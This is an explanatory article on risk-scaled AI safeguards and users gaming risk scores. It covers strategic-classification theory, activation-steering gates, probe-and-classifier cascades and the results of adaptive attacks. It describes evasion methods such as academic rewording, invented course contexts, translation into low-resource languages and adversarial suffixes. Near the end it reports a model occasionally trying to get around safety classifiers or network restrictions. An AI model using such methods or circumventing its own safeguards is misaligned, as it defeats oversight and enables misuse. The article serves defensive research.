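# Risk-scaled AI safeguards when users can game the risk score

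## What is a risk-scaled safeguard, and how can users game it?

A risk-scaled safeguard is a control on an AI system that estimates how likely a request is to lead to harm and gives less help when the estimated risk is higher. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use such controls because honest users and criminals often ask for the same thing. Software security is the usual example. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announces who may use the company's strongest security tools, gives the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send it to fix the flaws before anyone else finds them, while an attacker who has obtained another firm's code might send it to find a way into that firm's systems.

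Before the user gets an answer, an estimator gives the request a risk score, which is a learned estimate of how likely the request is to lead to harm. The estimator is often a separate model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. Its input can include much more than the message itself. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists files, web search results and stored memory among the things the company's checks cover. So the same five words might score low beside a half-built web shop and high beside the control software of a power station.

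A rule called the gate then turns the risk score into a response. Suppose the request scores 6 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 10 (almost certainly harmful). A binary gate allows only a full answer or a refusal, depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. The programmer and the attacker sent the same text, so they get the same response wherever the threshold is set. If it is 5, both get a refusal, and if it is 7, both get a full list of the flaws and perhaps code that exploits them.

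A graded response allows levels between a refusal and a full answer. The model might list the flaws and explain how to fix each one, but write no attack code. The programmer then gets nearly all the help he wanted, while the attacker still has to write the attack code. Access is the share of the full model's help that a user receives, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full answer, and this middle response might count as 0.6. Using a single number makes different gates comparable, but it doesn't reflect that the same partial answer is more useful to the programmer than to the attacker.

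Anthropic's gate for Opus 5 covers only part of this example. Users can still have the model scan source code for vulnerabilities, but if they ask it to look for them in a compiled program or to write an exploit, Anthropic may hand the request to an older model. Anthropic doesn't explain on the page why it treats source code differently, but a plausible reason is that people who have a program's source code are more likely to own the program.

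Some safeguards produce no visible risk score. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes filters made from a general-purpose language model with written instructions to allow or block. An operator can tighten a filter that outputs a continuous score by moving the threshold, but has to rewrite the instructions if the filter outputs only a verdict. Such a filter still estimates risk internally, and users can still learn which wordings get a better verdict.

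### The responses in use

Refusal is the oldest and simplest response. It can also apply to more than a single request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers who build on the company's models, a customer can temporarily lose access to the model if suspicious activity exceeds set thresholds. OpenAI acknowledges there that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

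A partial answer continues the conversation but leaves out the dangerous detail. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points to safer alternatives. For example, a question about how car thieves work gets a broad overview of well-known methods. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026), a test set for this behaviour, distinguishes two kinds of partial answer. A model can stay on the risky topic and keep its answer general, or it can recast the request as a safer task and help with that task concretely.

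Some methods scale the safeguard inside the model. In *Risk-Adaptive Activation Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, Park, Seo and Choi (2025) push the model's internal activations more strongly towards refusal as the risk score rises.

Fallback passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, so the user still gets an answer, though not the best one available. Anthropic has built the safeguards of several models around fallback, including Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in 2026.

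The last response is to ask for identification, which, unlike the others, changes the safeguard for a particular person. OpenAI's classifiers refuse vetted security workers less often, but requests that amount to stealing credentials stay blocked for everyone. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets to use them. Anthropic also runs verification programmes for security and life-science users, and its safeguards use signals about how trustworthy an account is. For the programmer with the vulnerable code, identification could settle what his five words left unclear.

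### Gaming, honest rewording and error

All of these responses except identification depend on text that users write. Yuan and colleagues show how much the wording can matter. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model that had learned to either comply or refuse, two requests for the same electrical details of how to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like a terse engineering specification but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light".

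Suppose a user sends the second version, is refused, and then sends the first. Whether this is gaming depends on the user. A stage technician may have switched to trade vocabulary because it describes the job more exactly. This is honest rewording, which adds true information or drops a part of the request that the user never needed. An arsonist who makes the same switch is gaming, which means changing how a request looks to the estimator without changing what the user wants from it. If two strangers had each sent one version without thinking about the filter, the different outcomes would be estimator error.

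A request's natural score is the score it would get if its author did not try to influence it. Error is a gap between the natural score and the real risk, and honest rewording tends to narrow it. Gaming creates a second gap, between the natural score and the score the gate receives.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming more strictly, as a change that alters the classifier's prediction but not the true label. A change that alters both is improvement. The paper's running example is a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. An applicant who contributes more may become a better engineer, or may only look like one. For an AI request, improvement means asking for something less dangerous, such as a patch instead of an exploit. The strict definition also counts the technician's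 truthful clarification as gaming, because the request was harmless both before and after the rewrite. It seems better to treat honest rewording separately, because a safeguard that punishes it makes honest people worse off without preventing misuse.

Gaming isn't always malicious. A programmer who makes up a university course to get past an overcautious filter is gaming it, even if they only want to fix a bug. Miller and colleagues point out that the word often carries a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system.

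The gate cannot observe any of this. A user can write "I maintain this library" just as easily when it is false. Anthropic tells users on its help page that editing a message before retrying often helps after a fallback. That is sensible advice for someone whose harmless request triggered the fallback, but it is just as useful to an attacker.

Estimator error is large enough to matter even when nobody is gaming the score. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open-source guard models, which score text for safety from 0 to 1, with anything under 0.5 counting as unsafe. In one example, a guard model scored two polite refusals by a chatbot. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" got 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" got 0.41 and so counted as unsafe. For texts that began in the uncertain middle of the scale, at least one harmless paraphrase flipped the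 verdict in 24% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. These were chatbot answers rather than user requests, so the figures don't carry over directly, but a model that is sensitive to surface wording could misjudge requests in the same way.

Uppaal and colleagues worded each of 115 dual-use requests, which have both a plausible honest purpose and a plausible harmful one, in five ways and gave them to 20 models. On average, a model answered all five versions safely for 53% of the requests and all five unsafely for 21%. For the remaining 25%, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording. Another language model graded the answers. In a check on a sample, it rated the harm in dual-use cases well below what human annotators did, so some of the differences between versions may be grading errors. Even with a generous allowance for such errors, small changes in wording determine whether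 many requests get a safe or an unsafe answer.

Gaming pushes risk scores down, while random error doesn't systematically favour the user. But a user can exploit random error to get a lower score by trying five phrasings and keeping the one that gets through. This doesn't require any understanding of the estimator.

### Goodhart's law

A more accurate estimator may not solve the problem, because its accuracy is measured on past requests and the gate gives people a reason to write different ones.

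In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart argued, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote his original wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Later writers have applied the idea far more widely, and the popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

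*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. Pupils from homes with many books do better at school, so the number of books at home is a useful predictor. If a school starts to admit pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with cheap books that no one will read. The old data were accurate, but they came from parents who had no reason to buy books for show.

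The same thing can happen to a risk score. Suppose that in last year's logs, requests that mentioned a university course came almost entirely from students, and blunt requests for an exploit came mostly from attackers. An estimator that learns this pattern will do well on any test set from the same logs. Then the company switches the gate on. Attackers whose blunt requests fail start to mention a course, and the unchanged estimator now gives low scores to both students and attackers. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) describes this loop for filters on language models. Attackers use another language model to rewrite a blocked prompt as a hypothetical or academic question, so the filter changes the requests it receives.

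An ordinary accuracy test will miss this because its examples date from before users had a reason to adapt. Wording is also unusually easy to manipulate. In the old logs, mentioning a course was associated with harmless intent but didn't cause it. How unreliable the score becomes depends on how much users gain from lowering it and how hard it is to lower.

### What a lower score is worth

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their inputs to get a better outcome. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, a designer publishes a classifier, and each subject then decides whether changing their input is worth the effort or expense. Applying this model to a gate requires only a few quantities.

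| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s | Natural score of the request, from 0 to 10 | 7 |
| t | Threshold of a binary gate; scores up to t get a full answer | 5 |
| a(s) | Access that the gate gives at score s, from 0 to 1 | 1 up to a score of 5, 0 above it |
| v | Value of full access to the user | 6 |
| c | Cost to the user of lowering the score by one point | 2 |
| v/c | Reach | 3 |

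A user who brings a request down from its natural score s to some lower score r ends up with

v × a(r) − c × (s − r).

The first term is the value of the help the user receives, and the second is what the user loses by disguising the request. In the example, a user who sends the request unchanged, with a score of 7, is refused and gains nothing. Lowering the score to 5 subtracts 2 × 2 = 4 from the user's payoff but brings full access worth 6, for a net gain of 2, so this user will game. A user with the same v and c whose request has a natural score of 9 would lose 8 to get help worth 6, and so will accept the refusal.

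The user breaks even at a fall of three points, which is v divided by c. This is the user's reach, the largest fall in score that is worth its cost. Hardt and colleagues use the same condition in different units. Their subjects get +1 if the classifier accepts them and −1 if it rejects them, so being accepted instead of rejected is worth 2, and nobody changes their features unless the cost is below 2. Only the ratio matters, so if the value of full access and the cost of disguise both double, nobody's behaviour changes.

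Besides the effort of typing, the cost c includes any damage the disguise does to what the user wanted. Hardt and colleagues note that a spammer who deletes the link to malware gets past the filter, but the message no longer does its job. An attacker who poses as a student may likewise get an answer suited only to a classroom. The cost can also include money. Anthropic charges for certain requests that its classifiers stop before any output appears, including those flagged for biology. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

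Both v and c differ from user to user, and treating every point as equally hard to remove is a simplification. Dropping one alarming word may lower the score by the first point with almost no effort, while the last few points may require a thorough disguise. Still, reach gives a rough idea of how far a gate's scores can drift from the natural ones.

It also shows why the shape of the gate might matter. Under a binary gate, a user gains or loses all of v depending on which side of t the request falls. A graded response spreads v over many points of the scale, so lowering the score by one point gains the user less. But it also gives a reason to lower the score to users who would have had no reason to do so under a binary gate, because a slightly lower score now gets them a slightly better answer. A designer who wants to limit harm without failing honest users therefore needs to know which effect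 is larger, and so whether grading the response helps once users adapt.

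## How do AI systems turn a risk score into a graded response?

A gate can act on a risk score inside the model, by changing the model's computations as it writes, or outside the model, by deciding which model handles the request. The three published methods described first all work inside small open models, whose internals anyone can read and edit. Anthropic's products rely on checks that can stop the model from handling a request. Companies can also train a model to write safe partial answers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but then no separate gate sets the level of help.

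### Activation steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them, called an activation. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Some concepts, including refusal, roughly match a direction in that space.

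To find such a direction, researchers run the model on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, v. Activation steering adds this vector to an activation, h, while the model is working:

h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets the strength of the push. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for refused prompts and (1, 1) for answered ones. Then v is (2, 0), and a push with λ = 0.5 moves an activation of (1.2, 4) to (2.2, 4). The first number is now closer to the average for refused prompts, and the second, which is unrelated to refusal, stays the same.

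These directions help cause refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, removed a harmfulness direction from the activations of three open models. The share of harmful requests refused fell to almost zero in one model and below 15% in the other two.

Applying a defence at the same strength to every request hurts honest users. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that one such defence refused 69% of harmless prompts when it was left on all the time. The strength λ therefore has to depend on the request, and the rule that sets it is called the gate.

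### Moving part of the way to a refusal

Park and colleagues designed Risk-adaptive Activation Steering for models that take images as well as text. The question "How can I make the item in the image?" is harmless if the image shows a chair but dangerous if it shows a bomb. The researchers found that models attend too little to the dangerous object to tell the two cases apart reliably.

Their method first adds a short description of the image and a safety instruction to the query. This makes harmful queries easier to recognise but also makes the model overcautious with harmless ones, so the method uses the expanded query only to estimate the risk, and the model answers the original.

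To get the estimate, the model starts a reply to the reworded query. The method compares the probabilities of the first three tokens with those in the model's typical replies to 50 plainly harmful text queries. The first token counts most, with weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.09. The comparison gives a similarity S, which a curve turns into a risk score between 0 and 1:

r = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(S − S₀)))

Here S₀ is the average similarity for a sample of 100 harmful queries, and α sets how steeply the curve rises. A query with similarity S₀ gets a risk score of 0.5.

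The last step changes the model's final-layer activation, x, as it begins its answer to the original query:

x′ = x + r(μ − x)

The target μ is the average activation at the same position in replies to the 50 harmful queries. With r = 0 the activation doesn't change, with r = 0.3 it moves 30% of the way to μ, and with r = 1 it becomes μ. The method changes activations only for the first three tokens, because a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" usually stays a refusal.

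Moving halfway to a refusal doesn't necessarily produce half an answer, though. The final activation determines a score for each possible next word, and these scores mix in the same proportion as the activations. Suppose the model on its own favours "Sure" over "I'm" by 4 points, while μ favours "I'm" by 6. After steering, the lead of "Sure" is

4(1 − r) − 6r = 4 − 10r,

which reaches zero at r = 0.4. If the model always picks the likeliest word, a risk score of 0.39 gives "Sure" and one of 0.41 gives "I'm". The strength of the push is graded, but the response flips at a threshold, which differs from one request to the next. If the model instead picks words at random according to their probabilities, a higher risk score makes a refusal more likely, but any single reply will still tend to be one or the other. Park and colleagues measure attack success, which counts each reply as harmful or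 not, so their results can't show how much help a request in the middle of the scale gets.

The researchers tested whether the smooth curve helped by replacing it with a step that made the push all or nothing. On the model LLaVA-1.5-7B, attacks from three test sets succeeded 5.4%, 9.4% and 2.4% of the time with the step, and 4.1%, 8.3% and 2.2% with the curve. Grading therefore lowered attack success by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. The score on a general test of image understanding was 30.5 with either one. The quality of the risk estimate mattered far more. When the researchers kept the step but hid the image from the estimator, attack success on the second set rose from 9.4% to 26.0%.

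### Pushing in two directions

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, worked on text-only jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or structuring requests that get past a model's safeguards. They noticed that jailbreaks move the model's activations away from refusal, and that the further a request has moved, the harder it takes to push it back. Their gate measures this position along the refusal direction d:

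p = (h − m) · d

The point m is the average activation for harmful prompts that the model answers. The strength of the push is λᵣ = wp + b. To find w and b, the researchers took harmful prompts that the model had answered, increased the push until the model refused, and fitted the formula to the pairs of position and strength. They call this logistic regression, but the formula is a straight line. They then fine-tuned the formula with a small set of jailbreaks kept separate from the final test.

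The line slopes so that a request further from refusal gets a stronger push. An extreme disguise can therefore provoke a stronger response, whereas safeguards normally respond less strongly to disguised requests.

The trouble is that many harmless requests also lie far from refusal. AdaSteer therefore measures a second position, along a direction that separates harmless prompts from harmful ones that the model answers. A second straight line, fitted to harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused, sets the strength λ꜀ of a push towards answering. The full rule adds both pushes:

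h′ = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ꜀v꜀

On Llama 3.1, jailbreaks from an automated method called AutoDAN got an average push of 0.22 towards refusal and 0.03 towards answering, while ordinary instructions got 0.09 and 0.22. The model answered 98% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but only 74% when the push towards answering was removed.

The table gives attack success averaged over three test sets for Risk-adaptive Activation Steering and over seven kinds of jailbreak for AdaSteer. The AdaSteer averages for Llama are calculated from the seven individual results, because the average printed in the paper for the undefended model doesn't match them.

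| Method and model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Effect on harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-adaptive, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.9% | 4.9% | General score 30.5 → 30.5 |
| Risk-adaptive, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.8% | 4.6% | General score 35.6 → 35.4 |
| Risk-adaptive, Qwen-VL-Chat | 32.7% | 1.6% | General score 48.7 → 46.9 |
| Risk-adaptive, InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 24.0% | 4.4% | General score 50.1 → 50.0 |
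| AdaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.4% | 8.1% | Answered 94.4% → 97.9% |
| AdaSteer, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 8.3% | Answered 95.0% → 91.1% |
| AdaSteer, Gemma-2-9B | 69.7% | 14.1% | Answered 86.3% → 92.8% |

The figures in the last column measure different things. Park and colleagues used general tests of ability, which are weak evidence of how a system would handle a request like the programmer's "find vulnerabilities in my code". AdaSteer was tested on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so its figures are more informative here.

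Steering a model towards answering can also weaken its resistance to jailbreaks. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four open models to stop them from refusing harmless requests. They tried five steering methods, in versions meant to preserve the refusal of harmful requests. With Llama-3.1-8B, the safety score on plain harmful requests started at 0.97 and never fell by more than 0.10. When they added known jailbreaks to the same kind of request, the score started at 0.55 and fell by between 0.19 and 0.30. Jailbreak resistance fell in all four models, probably because jailbreaks give harmful requests activations close to those of harmless ones, so steering the model to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer disguised harmful ones. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports the same trade-off with attackers who saw only the model's replies and revised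 their prompts accordingly.

AdaSteer would push the model towards answering a request disguised well enough to be scored as harmless, and the user could then receive more help than the unsteered model would have given. This did not happen in AdaSteer's own tests, where the jailbreaks got little or no push towards answering. Still, a lower score may help a user more under a gate that pushes both ways than under one that leaves low-risk requests alone.

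### A gate on every token

Both methods so far set their strength once for the whole request. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, set it separately for every token and every steered layer. Their method works on top of any existing steering method, which they write as a function T that turns an activation t into a steered one. The gate g then mixes the two:

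g(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ·t + b)))

t′ = (1 − g(t))t + g(t)T(t)

This is the same kind of mixture as in Risk-adaptive Activation Steering, with T(t) in place of the average refusal. The weights θ and b come from a logistic regression trained to distinguish unwanted text from neutral text. The regression needed only 32 examples of each.

The researchers showed how the gate affects unrelated requests by steering a model away from bananas, a stand-in for toxic content. Ordinary steering turned the model's continuation of a fairy tale about an old man into programming text. With the gate, the model continued the fairy tale, even though the maximum steering strength was twice as high.

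The main test measured how toxic the models' text was, not how often attacks succeeded. The researchers chose settings that worsened results by at most 3% on a general knowledge test and 5% on a measure of fluency. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, had a toxicity of 25.5% without steering. The best of three existing steering methods lowered this to 9.8%, and adding the gate lowered it to 4.0%. On the larger Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, adding the gate to the same method lowered toxicity from 15.6% to 12.8%. CAST, a rival method that makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to steer, reached 11.1% on that model. Only one of the three steering methods did better than CAST there with the graded gate, so grading doesn't consistently outperform a binary decision.

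Scoring every token could still make the system harder to game, because the gate also applies to the tokens the model writes. A user who disguises a question might trigger it anyway once the answer starts to turn harmful. However, the researchers tested the method on toxic prompts, not against users trying to hide what they wanted.

### Attackers who know about the gate

The main experiments on all three methods use fixed sets of prompts. People and programs produced many of the attack prompts to get past a model's ordinary training, rather than to lower the score that these gates compute. The results therefore don't show how the gates perform once attackers adapt.

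Tests of two related defences suggest that the difference can be large or small. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* used an automated attack with full access to the model's internals. The attack searches for a string of characters that makes the model answer a harmful request when added to it. Without a defence, it succeeded 41% of the time against Mistral-7B. A selective gate, which strengthens refusal only in layers where a detector finds harm, cut this to 18%. When the researchers reran the search to account for the gate, success rose to 44%, eliminating the gate's benefit.

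A second model acting as judge counted far fewer successes but also found a rise, from 3.7% to 15.3% over 300 attempts. When the researchers left the defence on for every request, the adapted attack succeeded only 2.3% of the time by that judge's count. The push towards refusal therefore still worked, but it came on in fewer layers because the new strings had lowered the detector's scores. This is gaming in the strict sense, since the added characters change the score but not what the attacker wants.

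The other defence remained effective when an attacker tried to evade it. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) measures how far an image has shifted a model's activations in a direction typical of jailbreaks, and removes the shift if it exceeds a threshold. An attack with a specially designed image patch succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 12% with it. An attacker who knew the threshold and tried to stay below it succeeded at most 14% of the time, a difference of two examples out of 100.

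One possible explanation is that the score in this defence measures the same shift that makes the jailbreak work. An attacker who lowers the score therefore weakens their own attack, which limits how far they can usefully lower it. But this was a single patch that had to work on all 100 examples, and an attacker who tailored a patch to each request might do better.

Attackers in both tests could also see the model's internals, whereas users of a commercial chatbot can only learn about the gate from the responses they get. These users may need many more attempts, but they can make them without knowing any of the mathematics.

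### Registering harm without refusing

A gate that relies on the model to refuse can fail even when the risk score is informative. Aziz and colleagues translated harmful and harmless requests into 23 languages and gave them to three open models. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages with little text on the web, such as Swahili, Sinhala and Yoruba.

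The researchers tested whether the models had understood the requests well enough to recognise the harm. They took a harmfulness direction from the widely used languages and measured how far along it requests in other languages lay. In most languages, the direction separated harmful from harmless requests well, even where the models usually answered both. But harmful requests scored lower than those in the widely used languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse.

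Translation is therefore an easy way to game a gate that uses such a score. An English speaker can lower a harmful request's score by translating it into Yoruba, without changing what they want. When a Yoruba speaker makes the same request in their own language, the low score is due to estimator error rather than gaming.

Aziz and colleagues partly fixed the problem by adjusting the threshold for each language, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. Their method adds the harmfulness direction when a request scores above the threshold and removes it otherwise. On average, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones in six such languages. When the researchers fitted AdaSteer with the same data, it refused 52.8% of harmless requests, while its refusal rate for harmful ones was only 6.8 percentage points higher than their own method's. The developers of the binary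 method ran this comparison, but it does show that graded steering can do worse than binary steering when its strengths don't suit the requests it receives.

Even when the gate correctly identified a request as harmful and pushed the model towards refusing it, the model sometimes answered anyway. These cases made up 68% of the harmful requests that Qwen2.5 still answered, but only 6% of those that Gemma 2 answered. A safeguard that blocks the request or sends it elsewhere avoids this failure because it doesn't rely on the model to refuse.

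### A cheap probe and a stronger classifier

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a safeguard of this kind for cybersecurity. A probe first reads the model's internal activations on all traffic. A probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum like the one in Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering, and it adds very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it and decides whether to block, taking the probe's result into account.

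A made-up example shows why a company would want both stages. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and that the probe flags 99% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. If the company blocked every flagged request, it would block about 50,000 harmless ones. Suppose it instead sends the roughly 51,000 flagged requests to the classifier, which confirms 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. The company then blocks only about 1,000 harmless requests, and the classifier, which takes more compute than the probe, runs on about 5% of the traffic.

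However, the two-stage system lets more harmful requests through, about 60 instead of 10, because it blocks a request only if both stages catch it. An attacker therefore needs to fool only one stage. The classifier never checks a request that gets past the probe, and if the probe flags the request, the attacker can still try to fool the classifier. The probe does have the advantage of reading the model's activations, which may register harm that the reply doesn't reflect. But a probe with a fixed threshold could suffer from the same downward shift that Aziz and colleagues found in less common languages.

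The decision is binary up to this point, but the response that follows is graded. Flagged cybersecurity requests fall back to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a report on the model's launch.

How much access a user keeps after a fallback from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests with safeguards off, Opus 5 wrote a complete exploit for the Firefox browser in 131 of 250 attempts, and Opus 4.8 in 22. If access is the older model's success rate divided by the newer model's, someone who wants a working exploit keeps about 0.17 of the full model's help. In another test, the models had to find flaws in open-source programs and start to exploit them. Opus 5 made at least some progress on 79.4% of targets and Opus 4.8 on 38.5%, so access is about 0.48. The older model's own safeguards may reduce both figures further. Still, falling back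 removes more of the help with finished attacks than of the help with finding flaws, which is roughly what a designer would want.

Anthropic's tests included attackers who could adapt to the gate, unlike the main experiments on the three steering methods. Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples of misuse, then repeatedly added attacks from automated attackers. In the test, another language model tried to get Opus 5 to complete tasks such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom. The attacker could make up to 400 calls, learned each time whether the safeguard had blocked it, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic reports a very low attack success rate, similar to that for Fable 5.

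Outside testers had little more success. One firm spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using prompts tailored to that task that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. A second firm spent about 16 hours, and a third ran an automated attacker with 150 attempts per task. Neither completed any tasks. These tests are better evidence about gaming than a fixed set of prompts, but they cover a limited number of attempts, and real attackers can keep going for months. They also count only completed tasks, so they don't show how much useful help an attacker got along the way.

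Sometimes the model, rather than the user, tries to game the safeguards. While Anthropic's staff were using Opus 5, the company caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a task, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored. In such cases, an honest user may not know the safeguard exists.

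## What happens when users game a simple allow-or-refuse threshold?

A user who games an allow-or-refuse threshold has no reason to lower the risk score past the threshold, because going lower takes more effort and doesn't improve the answer. At least in theory, this makes gaming easy to predict, so a designer can allow for it in advance.

In the game that Hardt and colleagues analyse, the designer publishes the classifier, and users then change their inputs in response. The designer wants to classify each changed input by the true type of the original, so letting a disguised harmful request through counts as a mistake.

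In the notation introduced earlier, a user with natural score s picks the score r that maximises v × a(r) − c × (s − r). Under a binary gate with threshold t, the best response is:

- r = s if s is at or below t, because the gate already gives a full answer
- r = t if s is above t by less than v/c
- r = s if s is above t by v/c or more, because the disguise would cost at least as much as the answer is worth

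Under a threshold of t, every request with a natural score below t + v/c therefore gets a full answer. To refuse requests with natural scores of H or higher, a designer has to publish a threshold of H − v/c, which is H minus the users' reach.

Hardt and colleagues turned this into a learning algorithm. The designer supplies labelled examples from before anyone gamed and a description of what gaming costs. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm computes who would get through after gaming and counts the mistakes. It keeps the threshold with the fewest. With enough examples, its accuracy comes as close as the designer likes to the best possible, provided that costs are "separable". Roughly, this means that each input has a value and the cost of changing one input into another is the difference between their values, as in c × (s − r). For general costs, even approximating the best classifier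 is NP-hard, so an efficient method that always works is very unlikely to exist.

The researchers also tried the approach on real review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador, but modelled the gaming. The approach beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their assumptions about how hard gaming would be were partly wrong.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, had already described spam filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a rule and the other responds. They trained filters on a few hundred of the oldest emails in each of four collections and tested them on later ones. In three collections, two kinds of filter that anticipated the spammers' response did better than ordinary filters. In the fourth, which covered only a few months, there was little difference. Because the emails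 were real, these results are some evidence that anticipating gaming helps in practice, although spam also changes for other reasons.

### A worked example

Suppose full access is worth v = 1 to every user and each point of reduction in a request's score lowers the user's payoff by c = 0.2. The reach, which is the most points a user would be willing to remove for full access, is then 5. Requests with natural scores above 7 are harmful and all others are harmless. If nobody gamed, the right threshold would be 7. Once users game, that threshold stops no requests, because even one at the top of the scale only has to fall by 3 points, which lowers the user's payoff by 0.6, less than access is worth.

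To stop the harmful requests, the designer has to lower the threshold to 2. A user whose request has a natural score of 7.5 then has to lower that score by 5.5 points, which would mean giving up 1.1 to get an answer worth 1.

An honest user whose request has a natural score of 4 gets a full answer without gaming the score when the threshold is 7. When the threshold is 2, she has to lower her score by 2 points, which reduces her net gain from 1 to 0.6. If she doesn't know how to do this, or thinks it would be dishonest, the gate refuses her. Oddly for a safeguard, the lower threshold is accurate only under the theory's assumption that harmless users with scores between 2 and 7 will game it too.

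The threshold also works only if users value the answer about equally. An attacker with v = 10 has a reach of 50 points on a 10-point scale. He would lose 2 by lowering his score from 10 to 0 and gain 10 from the answer, so no threshold on the scale stops him. The designer would have to refuse everyone or make gaming harder.

A much smaller difference in value still blocks some harmless requests. If answers are worth 1.4 to attackers and 1 to honest users, the attackers' reach is 7 and the threshold has to drop to 0. The honest users' reach is still 5, so harmless requests with natural scores between 5 and 7 get no answer, even if the users sending them are willing to game the score.

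### The cost to honest users

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measures the effect on honest users as the social burden, which is the average cost that people who deserve a positive verdict would have to incur to get one, whether or not they actually incur it. For the honest user at 4, that cost is 0.4.

They proved that the designer can't avoid this burden by choosing a different threshold. Their proof covers cases where larger improvements are harder for a person to show. Any threshold that is more accurate under gaming than the one that would be best without gaming also has a higher social burden. The Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the outcome when the designer commits to a rule first and correctly foresees how people will respond, has the highest accuracy. It also has the highest burden of any threshold worth considering, since a stricter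 threshold would hurt honest users and make the classifier less accurate.

The table shows this for the worked example, assuming that harmless requests are spread evenly over natural scores from 0 to 7 and harmful ones from 7 to 10, and that everyone games the score when they benefit from doing so.

| Threshold | Harmful requests that get a full answer | Social burden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 100% | 0 |
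| 5 | 100% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.36 |

The first two points of tightening stop no harmful requests, because users can still disguise all of them well enough to get through. Meanwhile, harmless requests between 5 and 7 now need a disguise. After that, each further point stops another third of the harmful requests but burdens honest users more than the previous point did.

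If honest users don't game the risk score, a gate with a threshold of 2 would refuse 71% of harmless requests. The real share would be far lower because most chatbot requests are nowhere near the threshold, but the refusals would fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

Milli and colleagues argue that designers should usually choose something between the two extremes, depending on how much each kind of harm matters. Anthropic made this kind of choice when it set the safety margin for Claude Fable 5.

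Milli and colleagues showed that the burden can also fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. They illustrated this with American credit scores. With an AI gate, a threshold of 2 instead of 7 won't affect someone who asks for a birthday poem. The burden probably falls most heavily on people whose harmless work sounds dangerous, such as security researchers.

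### Retraining instead of foresight

A company can wait to see what users send, retrain the gate on that data and repeat, without having to predict how users will respond. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this process in *Performative Prediction*. If it settles, it ends at a fixed point, a rule that is the company's best reply to the data users produce under that same rule, so retraining no longer changes it. A fixed point can differ from the Stackelberg equilibrium.

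In the worked example, suppose the company starts with a threshold of 7, harmful requests are as common as harmless ones, and both kinds of mistake count equally. All the harmful requests now arrive with a score of exactly 7. The company sees this, retrains and moves the threshold to just below 7. Users adjust their scores to match, and the harmful requests cluster at the new threshold.

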